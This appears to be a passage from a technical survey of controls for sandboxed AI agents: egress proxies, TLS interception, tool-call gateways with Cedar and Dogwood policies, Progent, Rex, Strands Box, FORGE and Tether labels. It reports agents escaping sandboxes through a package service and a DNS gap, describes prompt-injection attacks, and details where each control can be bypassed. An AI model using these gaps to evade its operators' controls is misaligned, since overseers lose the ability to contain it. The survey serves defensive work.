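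The agent's messages to the model also have to leave the sandbox. They go to a reserved name, `inference.local`, which the proxy handles without consulting OPA. If a process reuses one of these connections for a different kind of request, the proxy refuses the request and closes the connection, because the process had permission only to contact the model. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to distrust remembered approvals.

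### Connection-level and request-level checks

OpenShell's connection-level check covers only the host, the port and the calling program. If these match, the proxy relays everything that follows. Every destination works this way unless the operator adds a `protocol` field to its entry. This may be enough for a server that only distributes public packages, but it gives only coarse control over GitHub, where the same host and port serve requests to read an issue, publish a file and delete a repository.

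A request-level check examines each request inside the connection. With `protocol: rest`, OpenShell checks the request's method and path against the operator's rules. The method is the requested action, such as `GET` (read), `PUT` (write) or `DELETE`, and the path identifies the item it applies to. Operators who don't need rules for particular paths can choose a preset such as `read-only`.

Rules based on a request's method and path work only if those show what the request does. Many services use GraphQL, a query language in which clients typically send every operation to one path with the same method and describe the operation in the body. A rule for that path would then allow all operations or none. OpenShell has a separate mode for GraphQL that reads each operation's type, name and top-level fields, and another for WebSocket connections, which stay open and carry a series of messages.

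Some checks need a proxy built for one service. In the web version of Claude Code, git traffic goes through a proxy that can verify that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. A rule based on URL paths could not check this, because git sends the branch name in the request body.

### Opening encrypted traffic

A proxy can check a request only if it can read it, and nearly all web traffic is encrypted. In an ordinary HTTPS connection, the client and the server agree on keys, so a proxy between them relays data it cannot read. The client confirms that it has reached the right server by checking the server's certificate, which links the server's name to its key and must be signed by a certificate authority the client already trusts.

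OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox when it starts, then sets environment variables such as `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` and `SSL_CERT_FILE` so that programs in the sandbox trust this authority. When curl connects to GitHub, the proxy answers in GitHub's place with a certificate for `api.github.com` signed by the sandbox's authority. curl accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the proxy decrypts, checks and passes on to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

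This method also relies on environment variables, but ignoring them does not help a program escape. A program that ignores them would not recognize the authority that signed the certificate and would normally end the connection. Using a separate authority for each sandbox also limits the damage if someone steals its private key, because the thief could impersonate any website only to programs in that sandbox.

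Because the proxy decrypts traffic, it handles every document and password in readable form, and a fault in it can expose them. It also cannot usefully decrypt some connections, such as those that use a protocol other than HTTP or require the client's own certificate. An operator can set `tls: skip` for these. The proxy can then still determine the host, port, program and amount of data, but not the method, path, headers or body, so it cannot apply request-level rules to that destination or add credentials.

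Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. It checks the host name that the client supplies against the allowlist, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach other hosts. The lack of decryption therefore weakens both the allowlist and any control over individual requests. Anthropic advises operators who need a stronger guarantee to add a proxy that decrypts traffic, which requires installing and managing its certificates.

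### A network rule for the inventory example

Suppose the status report belongs in one file of one repository. In OpenShell's format, the operator could write a rule along these lines:

```yaml
network_policies:
  status_report:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
        rules:
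          - allow:
              path: /repos/acme/ops/contents/report.txt
              method: PUT
```

The `enforcement` line is necessary because OpenShell's inspection rules only log violations by default. With this line, the proxy returns an error instead of forwarding a forbidden request. The table compares this rule with an allowlist that contains only `api.github.com` and port 443.

| Action in the sandbox | Host and port only | Full rule |
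|---|---|---|
| curl uploads the status report | Allowed | Allowed |
| curl uploads the report to another repository | Allowed | Refused |
| curl deletes a repository | Allowed | Refused |
| A Python script connects to GitHub directly | Allowed | Refused |
| curl uploads the report to another host | Refused | Refused |
| The agent copies the inventory over the report, and curl uploads it | Allowed | Allowed |

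The full rule is much stricter, but it still allows the inventory to be uploaded. This is because the two uploads differ only in their content, and the rule has no field for the content or for the file it originally came from.

The proxy can read the content of a request once it has decrypted it. Claude Code lets operators supply their own proxy with any rules, so an operator could have it search outgoing requests for lines from the inventory. This would catch a plain copy but miss a compressed or paraphrased one. The proxy would also need an up-to-date copy of the inventory. A host mediator, which performs approved requests itself, could control the content more closely.

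The rule does limit the damage, because the inventory can only end up in one file of one repository, and the harm depends on who can read that repository. Without any network rule, the inventory could go to a stranger's server.

### What an allowed service can reach

A host on an allowlist has connections of its own, which the list doesn't restrict. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) makes this the main objection to such lists. Operators usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it. According to GitLab, they should also ask what the service can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can reach it too.

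A package mirror, for example, is an internal server that keeps copies of public software packages so that programs in a sandbox can install them without internet access. The mirror has to connect to the internet to fetch the packages. It also accepts requests from untrusted code, and like any large program it probably has flaws. It resembles the compiler in Hardy's story, which could write to files that its users could not.

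An agent may not even need to take over the service. Anthropic's guide tells operators to make sure that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain cannot use that domain to trigger other network requests. GitHub, for instance, can run programs on its own machines when a repository changes, and those machines have internet access. The full rule in the inventory example offers some protection because it lets the agent change only the report file.

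According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at the company reached the internet in July through a package service their sandbox could use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering, although the company's safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet.

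The models in the July evaluation were highly capable and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. GitLab replies that the structure is common, because any system that runs code behind a list of allowed destinations has it, including the servers that automatically build and test software.

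A later test by OpenAI supports the objection more broadly. After the July incident, the company reduced the connections from its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its agents attack these environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access.

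The attackers in this test had a considerable advantage because OpenAI gave them source code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) that they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading its monitors. These results are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

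### Securing the services on the list

GitLab recommends treating each allowed service as part of the sandbox's boundary. If untrusted code can reach an internal service, the operator should secure that service as though it faced the public internet. For a package mirror, the operator can block administrative functions, which programs that only download packages don't need, and restrict outgoing connections to the registries the mirror serves. Someone who takes over the mirror can then reach no other part of the internet. GitLab also recommends monitoring the mirror's traffic. This should be fairly easy because the traffic is mostly short connections and small downloads, so a connection that stays open or a large outgoing transfer stands out.

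OpenAI's August report describes two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of machines, so a fault in either should not be enough to open a way out. OpenAI also wants to prevent sandboxed code and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

DNS queries need their own policy because they are also outgoing traffic, and a rule for web requests may not cover them. After the September incident, OpenAI restricted queries to approved domains and record types, according to Diario TI. It also added blocks at two independent layers, and Business Standard reports that either block would have prevented the access.

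A single-exit design can avoid part of this problem. According to Anthropic's guide, DNS lookups fail inside a container with no network. The proxy can do the lookup instead, so programs in the sandbox don't need to contact a DNS server. OpenShell's proxy does the lookup only after the policy has approved the host.

OpenAI no longer lets its most advanced models use the live internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company built an offline environment where these models browse a stored copy of the web. Some outside connections remain so that staff can run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the July incident that a developer should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now also monitors its models in all internal deployments that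 use tools.

Many operators cannot follow this example because their agents need live services that other companies run. The company in the inventory example can restrict its own package mirror's connections, but not GitHub's. It can only limit which requests reach GitHub and what the agent's account may do there.

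## Authorizing each tool call at a gateway

At the level of system calls, a $40 refund looks the same as a $4,000 one because in both cases a process connects to a payment service and sends a few hundred bytes. An egress proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the method and path, but the amount is usually in the body, in whatever format the payment service uses. A company's refund policy is about customers, orders and amounts. A tool call such as `process_refund` has fields for these, so a rule on the tool call can limit the refund directly.

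### Brooker's box and its one opening

Brooker argued for this kind of rule in January 2026. He wants a "box" around the agent, a deterministic control layer that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. He thinks alignment work and careful prompting help with what he calls liveness, which includes how often the agent succeeds and at what cost. But he considers them insufficient for safety because they work inside the agent, whereas a rule in the box applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

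His example is a cloud agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each agent session runs in an isolated environment, the Runtime, where it can execute code and store data. It can reach anything outside the Runtime only through the Gateway, where the policy applies. In the simplest case, an agent working for a person gets a subset of that person's permissions.

According to AWS, the Gateway enforces policy only on tool traffic routed through it. If an agent could run code with an open internet connection and a key to the payment service, it could bypass the Gateway and issue refunds with a short script. Brooker therefore relies on the Runtime to block packets to every destination except the Gateway, using what he calls "old-school network security controls".

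This makes the network rule very simple, because the allowlist has a single entry, but it also concentrates risk in that entry. GitLab's objection to allowlists applies here with some force, because the gateway connects to every tool the agent uses, and an attacker who took it over could presumably reach them all.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several AWS security services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They call denying tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. AWS has since built a service around this idea, Greenlight, which denies both tools and network destinations until a team allows them, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*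 (2026).

Much of this advice comes from the company that sells the gateway. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says large companies run agents on several clouds and platforms, and she doubts that the industry has worked out how to govern them together. She also says that customers who get their infrastructure and security controls from one provider need independent ways to test whether the controls work.

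Brooker also limits his argument to cloud agents and leaves agents on a developer's own machine for later posts. A local coding agent usually has its file and shell tools inside the harness, so calls to them never pass through a remote gateway.

### How Cedar decides

Operators write AgentCore policies in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon released in 2023. AWS's *Using Open Source Cedar to Write and Enforce Custom Authorization Policies* explains that the rules are separate from the application's code, and that the application sends each access request to an authorization engine for a decision. The engine is the decision point, and the gateway is the enforcement point.

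A Cedar request has four parts:

- the principal, who is making the request, such as an authenticated user;
- the action, such as a call to one particular tool;
- the resource, the thing the action applies to, which in Brooker's example is the gateway itself;
- the context, which holds further facts, including the arguments of the tool call.

Each rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and states conditions on these parts. The engine combines the rules as follows:

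allow(q) ⟺ (at least one permit rule matches q) and (no forbid rule matches q)

If no rule matches, the engine refuses the request, because a request needs a matching permit rule to go through. A matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. The engine refuses a $50 refund to such an account, even though the permit rule matches it.

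The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the same request always gets the same decision, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* points out. An auditor can therefore repeat an old request and get the original decision, as long as the rules have not changed. These properties also allow programs to analyse a set of rules mathematically, without trying every possible request. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools for this.

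Such analysis can help catch mistranslated policies. Few people want to learn Cedar, as Brooker admits, so AgentCore also accepts policies in ordinary language and converts them to Cedar. A converted rule may be valid and still not match what its author meant. Greenlight, which uses a language model to draft rules, flags conflicts between them and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block, so a reviewer can judge the rule by its effects on real cases.

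### The refund rule in numbers

Brooker's post includes a refund rule. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

If this is the only rule, the engine decides as follows:

| Request from `refund-agent` | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
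| A refund of 499 | Allowed | 499 is less than 500 |
| A refund of 500 | Refused | 500 is not less than 500 |
| Three separate refunds of 400 | All allowed | Each amount is less than 500 |
| A refund of 499 on an order that cost 30 | Allowed | The rule has no condition on the price |
| A call to any other tool | Refused | No permit rule matches |

The three refunds add up to 1,200, more than twice the limit for a single refund. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the first two refunds don't affect its decision on the third. An agent could make this mistake without an attacker, for example by retrying a refund after a misleading error message.

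The policy that Brooker describes in prose is much stricter. It caps a refund at the purchase price and allows only one refund per order. Enforcing the cap requires the request to include the purchase price from a reliable source. If the agent supplied the price as an argument, a confused or manipulated agent could supply the wrong one. Enforcing the one-refund limit requires a record of earlier refunds.

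The refund service could enforce both conditions itself, since it can look up the order and check for an earlier refund. Brooker notes that cloud services generally assume clients are malicious and strictly limit their access. When a service doesn't enforce such conditions, the gateway has to keep a record of earlier calls. AgentCore has been able to do this since August 2026 through Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that supports conditions on earlier calls.

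### Progent: a policy for each task

The refund rule works for every refund because the agent always does the same job. A general assistant does many different jobs, and a policy broad enough to allow all of them would block very little. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

A Progent policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When Progent blocks a call, by default the agent gets an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

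In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice with a certain subject line. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. This requires more tools, so the language model proposes a broader policy. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows messages only to that name.

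One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Because the legitimate request for more tools and the malicious one both come from emails, the model that writes the policy might be deceived into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding.

Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

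A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If it proves that none exist, the new policy is no broader than the old one and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve the change. In the experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval, which should reduce the careless approvals that NVIDIA's red team observed.

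Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. The revised version of their paper gives these attack success rates:

| Model running the agent | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

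GPT-4o wrote the policies in all three cases. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that chose which tools to allow for each task, without checking their arguments, blocked more useful work and let more attacks through.

The reduction falls from 38.9 percentage points with GPT-4o to 6.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, because Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most attacks without help. Both are older models, and the experiments include none from 2026, so they can't show how much Progent would add to a current model. The researchers also removed two of the original benchmark's attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They consider such attacks outside Progent's scope, since the agent makes only calls that the task allows.

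To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's check could not stop anything. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and how strictly Progent enforced them, not the solver's guarantee. With the initial policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a reviewer examined the initial policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed this reviewer was alert to security risks.

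*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on three points. Progent covers only tool calls, not harmful text output; its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies; and malicious tool results may cause an update that loosens the limits. The solver check addresses the third problem unless someone approves the bad update. Cedar's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies.

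A developer can build Progent into the agent's program, where it can check all tools but shares a process with the code it supervises. A user can instead run it as a separate proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent, which often include the shell.

### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Requests to paid models and services pass through a gateway, so it can limit what an agent consumes on other people's machines, which control groups cannot do. AgentCore's gateway got rate limits on August 6, 2026, according to Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026).

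AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that the gateway measures requests, tokens and connections because a limit on only one would miss heavy use of the other two. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool sends many requests. A task that needs a lot of reasoning uses many tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for. A long research session can hold a connection open while sending very little.

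An operator can set different limits for each user, group, tool or model, and a request must satisfy every limit that applies. In an example from AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, a group of basic users shares 100 requests per minute and each member may send at most 20. One runaway agent can therefore use only a fifth of the group's allowance. A limit of zero blocks access.

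This works only if the gateway can identify which user the agent is acting for. If the agent presents a token derived from the user's login, its calls count towards the user's limits. If it logs in under its own identity, the user's limits don't apply, and the operator must write separate limits for the agent.

The new limits restrict the rate of use and have no field for a spending cap. If a user may consume 40,000 tokens per minute and an agent gets stuck in a loop for eight hours, it can use 40,000 × 480 = 19.2 million tokens without exceeding the limit. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $192. The limits let the operator calculate this worst case in advance, but enforcing a fixed budget for the whole task would require a running total of spending.

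Rate limits also apply regardless of what a request does, so the gateway counts a request to rent a hundred servers as one. To limit the number of servers per call, an operator needs a Cedar condition on the arguments, such as a maximum of two. Even with that condition and a rate limit of five calls per minute, the agent could keep renting ten servers a minute until something else stopped it. The cloud provider's account quota is probably the better control, because it limits how many servers can run at once.

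AgentCore applies rate limits before it checks the policy, so calls that are then denied under the policy still count toward the limit. The gateway also lets requests through if the rate limit service is unavailable, so AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns operators not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary.

### What data a permitted tool may return

A rule about a tool call's name and arguments does not necessarily control what data the call returns. AWS introduces TOLAP, its object-level access control system for agent tools, with the example of an agent that queries a clinical database about a group of patients. AWS's permission system allows the agent to use the tool, the access token has the right scope, and the gateway logs the call, but none of these steps determines which patients' records the tool may return. Object-level control adds a decision about which individual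 records to allow.

One way to make such decisions is to pass the user's identity on to the service that holds the data. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an agent shared by sales and finance employees. Each employee's login token includes their department, which is sent with the agent's requests. The database then restricts access to that department's records, and Salesforce, an outside service for customer data, applies its own sharing rules. A prompt injection can change what the agent requests but not which records the services release. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* stresses that the agent's own code enforces none of these restrictions.

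The protection is weaker for document collections. The AWS example filters their results by department in the application layer, and AWS recommends separate collections for data that needs stricter isolation.

Enforcing access in the data layer is especially useful when a tool accepts free-form requests. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose agent has five tools, including the narrow `get_claim_details` and `text_to_sql`, which turns a question into a database query. It would be very hard to write a gateway rule that anticipates every query. Policyholders may see only their own claims, so the system controls access to rows and columns in the data layer, below both tools.

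An agent may also need fewer permissions than its user. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes a limit on what agents can do in the company's databases. In its example, agents may read data across the account but may write only to a sandbox database, even if their users can write elsewhere. Snowflake applies the limit to sessions it identifies as an agent's. It recognizes outside agents by how they identify themselves or by the type of account they use, so the limit presumably wouldn't apply to an agent that logs in as an ordinary user.

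### When the arguments do not show the effect

The main objection to authorizing tool calls is that some arguments barely constrain what the call will do. The amount in a refund call largely determines its effect. But suppose an agent has a shell tool whose only argument is a command line, and the operator allows only `pytest`, which runs a project's tests. The agent may have just written those tests, and they can read other files, start programs and open connections, but the gateway receives the same string whatever they do.

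The missing information is in the files, so analyzing the string more carefully doesn't solve this. Shi and colleagues choose the tool call as the checkpoint partly because tool calls have structured arguments, unlike the model's reasoning. A shell command technically has a structured argument, a string in a named field, but that string can start a program of any length. The two identical uploads in the inventory example are another case of the same problem.

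An operator can give the agent narrow tools instead of a shell. For the inventory task, these might be `check_inventory`, which runs fixed checks and returns only the number of errors, and `send_status`, which uploads that number to one fixed location. The agent cannot send the inventory because it never receives it. The gateway's rules are simple because each tool has one purpose and few arguments.

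This suits repetitive work such as refunds or status reports much better than programming, because a coding agent constantly needs commands that nobody anticipated. A tool can also do more than its name suggests. For example, `run_tests` executes whatever code is in the test files, so it needs a sandbox that limits file and network access.

### Checking each operation of a script

Another approach is to let the agent write scripts but check every operation as the script runs. AWS released open-source software for this, called Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), on May 4, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* explains that code review, approval workflows and lists of allowed commands offer little protection when an agent writes the code at run time.

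Scripts for Rex use Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files, the network or other programs. A script can reach these only through functions that Rex provides, and each function requests a decision from Cedar before it makes the underlying system call. This applies to file access, network calls, signals to processes and queries about the system, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*.

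In AWS's demonstration, a two-line script writes a greeting to a file and reads it back. The policy permits opening and reading files. Rex stops the script at the first line with an error that the policy does not permit it to create `/tmp/hello.txt`. After the operator adds `create` and `write` to the policy, the same script runs to the end. Rex bases its decision on the operation the script attempts, regardless of how the agent wrote the code. The agent receives the error and can try something else.

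The policy belongs to the machine's owner. Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* describes a setup in which the caller sends only a script. AWS's permission system determines which of several prepared policies the caller may use, and Cedar then checks each operation against that policy. For instance, a monitoring agent could have a policy for reading logs, while a repair agent has one that also allows it to restart services.

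Like the kernel sandboxes, Rex checks operations and ignores the text of the command. But it does the checking in an interpreter, so the interpreter and its functions become part of the trusted computing base. The agent also has to write its scripts in Rhai. Existing programs such as compilers and package managers make their own system calls, which Cedar does not check. Rex therefore works well for administrative jobs like reading logs or restarting a service, but poorly for building software.

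Freestone (2026), in *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*, welcomes the design but argues that it does not address the more important problem of data security. The inventory example supports his argument, because the task needs both the inventory file and the connection to GitHub, and Cedar would approve each operation individually.

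## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

In both the inventory leak and the three refunds of 400, each step is acceptable by itself, but the sequence causes the harm. A rule that applies to one request at a time can't distinguish such a sequence from a harmless one, however precisely the operator writes the rule.

Narrow tools can prevent such sequences, but a coding agent needs a general shell. The best argument for a policy with memory is that, without it, the operator then has to either block work the user asked for or allow the leak. The layers also have to share that memory. The agent reads the inventory through the file system and sends the report through the network, so a record kept only by the network proxy would not include the read that makes the upload harmful.

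To track what an agent has already done, a policy layer can keep an event history, which is a log of the agent's actions, or use information-flow labels. These labels mark how sensitive data is, and the monitor copies them to anything derived from that data.

### Dogwood: conditions on earlier events

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, uses an event log that rules can refer to in a `when temporal` clause. The log contains one event for each tool call the agent requests and another for the outcome, with the arguments and the principal. Before each decision, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the log and adds the result to the request's context for Cedar, as InfoQ explains.

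Suppose an operator wants the tests to pass before the agent pushes any code, which is one of Brooker's examples. With made-up tool names, the rule could look like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"push_branch", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"edit_file"::request{} since within 1h
  Action::"run_tests"::response{ output.passed: true }
};
```

The rule permits a push only if the tests passed within the last hour and the agent has not requested an edit since then. A simpler operator, `formerly within`, would require only that the tests passed within that hour, so the agent could break the code afterwards and still push it. Even the stricter version works only if the agent has no way to change files except `edit_file`. If the agent also has a shell, it can run a script that edits the code without producing an `edit_file` event.

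Running totals need similar care. InfoQ recounts an example from Dogwood's developers in which an operator wants to cap total transfers at $5,000. The agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once, before any has finished.

| Request | Total of completed transfers | Total of requested transfers, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

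A rule that sums response events gets zero each time and allows all three transfers, while a rule that sums request events refuses the third. The rules differ by one word, and both work correctly when the agent makes one transfer at a time, so a simple test could easily miss the mistake.

An operator can also block the network after a sensitive read:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"http_request", resource)
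when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  Action::"read_file"::response{ input.path: "data/servers.csv" }
};
```

As long as the log records every read and every request, this rule prevents the inventory leak, whatever the agent does with the file in between. It also blocks the status report, because the agent has to read the inventory for the local checks and can't make HTTP requests for 24 hours after each read.

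In AgentCore, each history belongs to one session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller creates the session's ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. A call limit therefore applies only within a session, and an agent that could choose its own ID could restart the count. It is safer for a component outside the agent's control to set the ID. A temporal condition can cover at most the last 24 hours, and each policy can contain up to three temporal operators. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions because their recorded history no longer matches the rules.

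Temporal conditions also reduce the operator's assurance. Cedar's tools for mathematical analysis do not support them, which is why Dogwood's developers made it a separate language. Evaluation can take longer as the log grows. The log also becomes a security component, since a forged event or a wrong timestamp can change a decision. The log may also contain sensitive data, so InfoQ notes that the operator needs a policy on how long to keep it.

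### Strands Box: one history for four checkpoints

When an agent runs a Python script, a gateway logs only one call, no matter what the script reads. Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, extends the history to include the agent's actions on its own machine. It is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon, with Linux support planned.

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes the design. Seatbelt confines the agent and leaves it four checkpoints through which to act:

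- a shell interpreter, which runs its commands;
- a Python interpreter, which runs its scripts;
- a broker, which passes on its calls to MCP servers;
- a gateway, which carries its network traffic.

Each checkpoint gets a decision from a local Dogwood engine before carrying out an action, and the engine refuses anything that no rule permits. Rex decides on each operation of a script separately, but in Strands Box all four checkpoints write to one event history. One rule can therefore block outgoing HTTP requests after the agent reads a customer-data directory, whether it read the directory with a shell command or a Python script. In a demonstration, a rule lets an agent post to the chat service Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth post within that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it has to wait.

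The history doesn't include every file access, though. An operator can use a configuration file, `box.toml`, to grant the agent direct access to files. The operating system then limits access to these files, but the agent's reads and writes bypass the engine and aren't recorded in the history. If the operator grants access to the customer-data directory this way, the rule about customer data has no effect. Help Net Security advises against granting direct access to such files, so that the agent can reach them only through the interpreters.

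Sistla and colleagues point out a related gap in the log, which records file events only for commands that the shell interpreter implements itself. Other permitted programs run in a separate sandbox that produces no file events, so the log holds only the text of their commands. These programs presumably include most compilers and build tools, which a coding agent uses constantly.

Strands Box also has a larger trusted computing base than a plain sandbox. Seatbelt ensures that actions go through the checkpoints, but the policy holds only if both interpreters, the broker and the gateway handle every action correctly. Brooker acknowledges that more code means more opportunity for bugs, and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy. He still considers the approach right for the problems that customers report, and notes that the developers wrote the code in Rust, which prevents many memory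 errors, and tested and fuzzed it (ran it on large numbers of generated inputs to find faults). These precautions make faults less likely, but a Python interpreter is much larger and harder to verify than the monitor Anderson wanted.

### Copies that the history does not connect

Even a shared history doesn't show which file an upload contained. In Strands Box, the event for an upload includes the host, method and body size, and no event links the files a command read to the files it wrote. Sistla and colleagues write a rule that infers the link. If one command read the inventory and wrote the report, the rule treats this as a copy and refuses the next upload of the report.

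This rule misses the leak if the data passes through a temporary file on the way. The operator can add a second rule that links two copies, and a third that links three. Dogwood does not support recursion, so the operator has to write out each kind of chain. If m kinds of action can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and up to three copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and none of them covers a chain of four.

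A broader rule could refuse to upload any file that the agent wrote after reading the inventory. It covers chains of any length, but it also blocks uploading a status report that the agent has just copied from a public template.

Sistla and colleagues are comparing Dogwood with their own system, so their choice of example naturally favours their own. They did not run Dogwood and Strands Box on their benchmarks, partly because the built-in shell does not support arbitrary Linux programs, but the counting argument does not depend on a benchmark.

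### Recursive rules over an event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that doesn't need the chains written out. FORGE stores the history as a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and edges connect each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Operators write policies in Datalog, a database language that supports recursive rules.

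In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document, which contains an injected instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The policy defines which events carry secrets:

secret(e) ⟺ e is sensitive input, or e depends on some event f with secret(f)

It defines untrusted(e) in the same way, starting from untrusted input. FORGE blocks an external message if both properties hold. The email depends on both the vendor's document and the confidential file, so FORGE blocks it. An email that depends only on a public document can go out. Because the definition is recursive, one rule covers a chain of dependencies of any length.

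The graph also supports rules about required steps, such as refusing a protected call unless its history contains an approval. The graph can span several agents, so an approval that one agent obtained can count for another. Datalog always reaches a definite answer from a finite set of facts, which matters because the agent has to wait for the decision.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They report that agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE than with an information-flow defence, and that attack success rates under the two differed by no more than the variation between runs.

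The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every action before it takes effect and the facts in the graph describe the dependencies correctly. Describing them correctly is fairly simple for an email tool, because the content of the message comes from the model's context. It is harder for a shell command, since neither the command's text nor its output reliably shows which files it read and changed. Sistla and colleagues' main objection to earlier information-flow designs for agents is that those designs assume the effects of each tool are known in advance.

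### Labels on files in Tether

Tether, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, stores the combined effect of past copies as a label on each file, so it doesn't need a log of those copies.

The labels form a scale, Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, where x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x. The join of two labels, x ⊔ y, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. On this scale it is simply the higher of the two. (Tether also has a second scale, which separates trusted from untrusted data and follows the same rules.)

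Let σ(f) be the label on the content of file f. When a command copies f to g, the monitor sets

σ(g) := σ(f) ⊔ (the label of the directory that contains g)

When a command combines several files into one, the monitor labels the new file with the join of their labels. The simplest upload rule allows a file f to leave only if σ(f) ⊑ Public, where σ(f) is the file's label.

At the start of the inventory task, the operator labels the inventory Sensitive, and everything else is Public.

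| Command | Action that Tether infers | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | Upload the report to `api.github.com` | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy | Copy the inventory to the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
| Second upload | Upload the report to `api.github.com` | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

The two uploads have the same text and produce the same action, but their labels differ. If the agent first copies the inventory through one or more temporary files, each copy keeps the label and the same rule blocks the upload. A report copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can upload it. Labels can also become less restrictive. If the agent overwrites the report with the template, the report becomes Public again because none of the old content remains.

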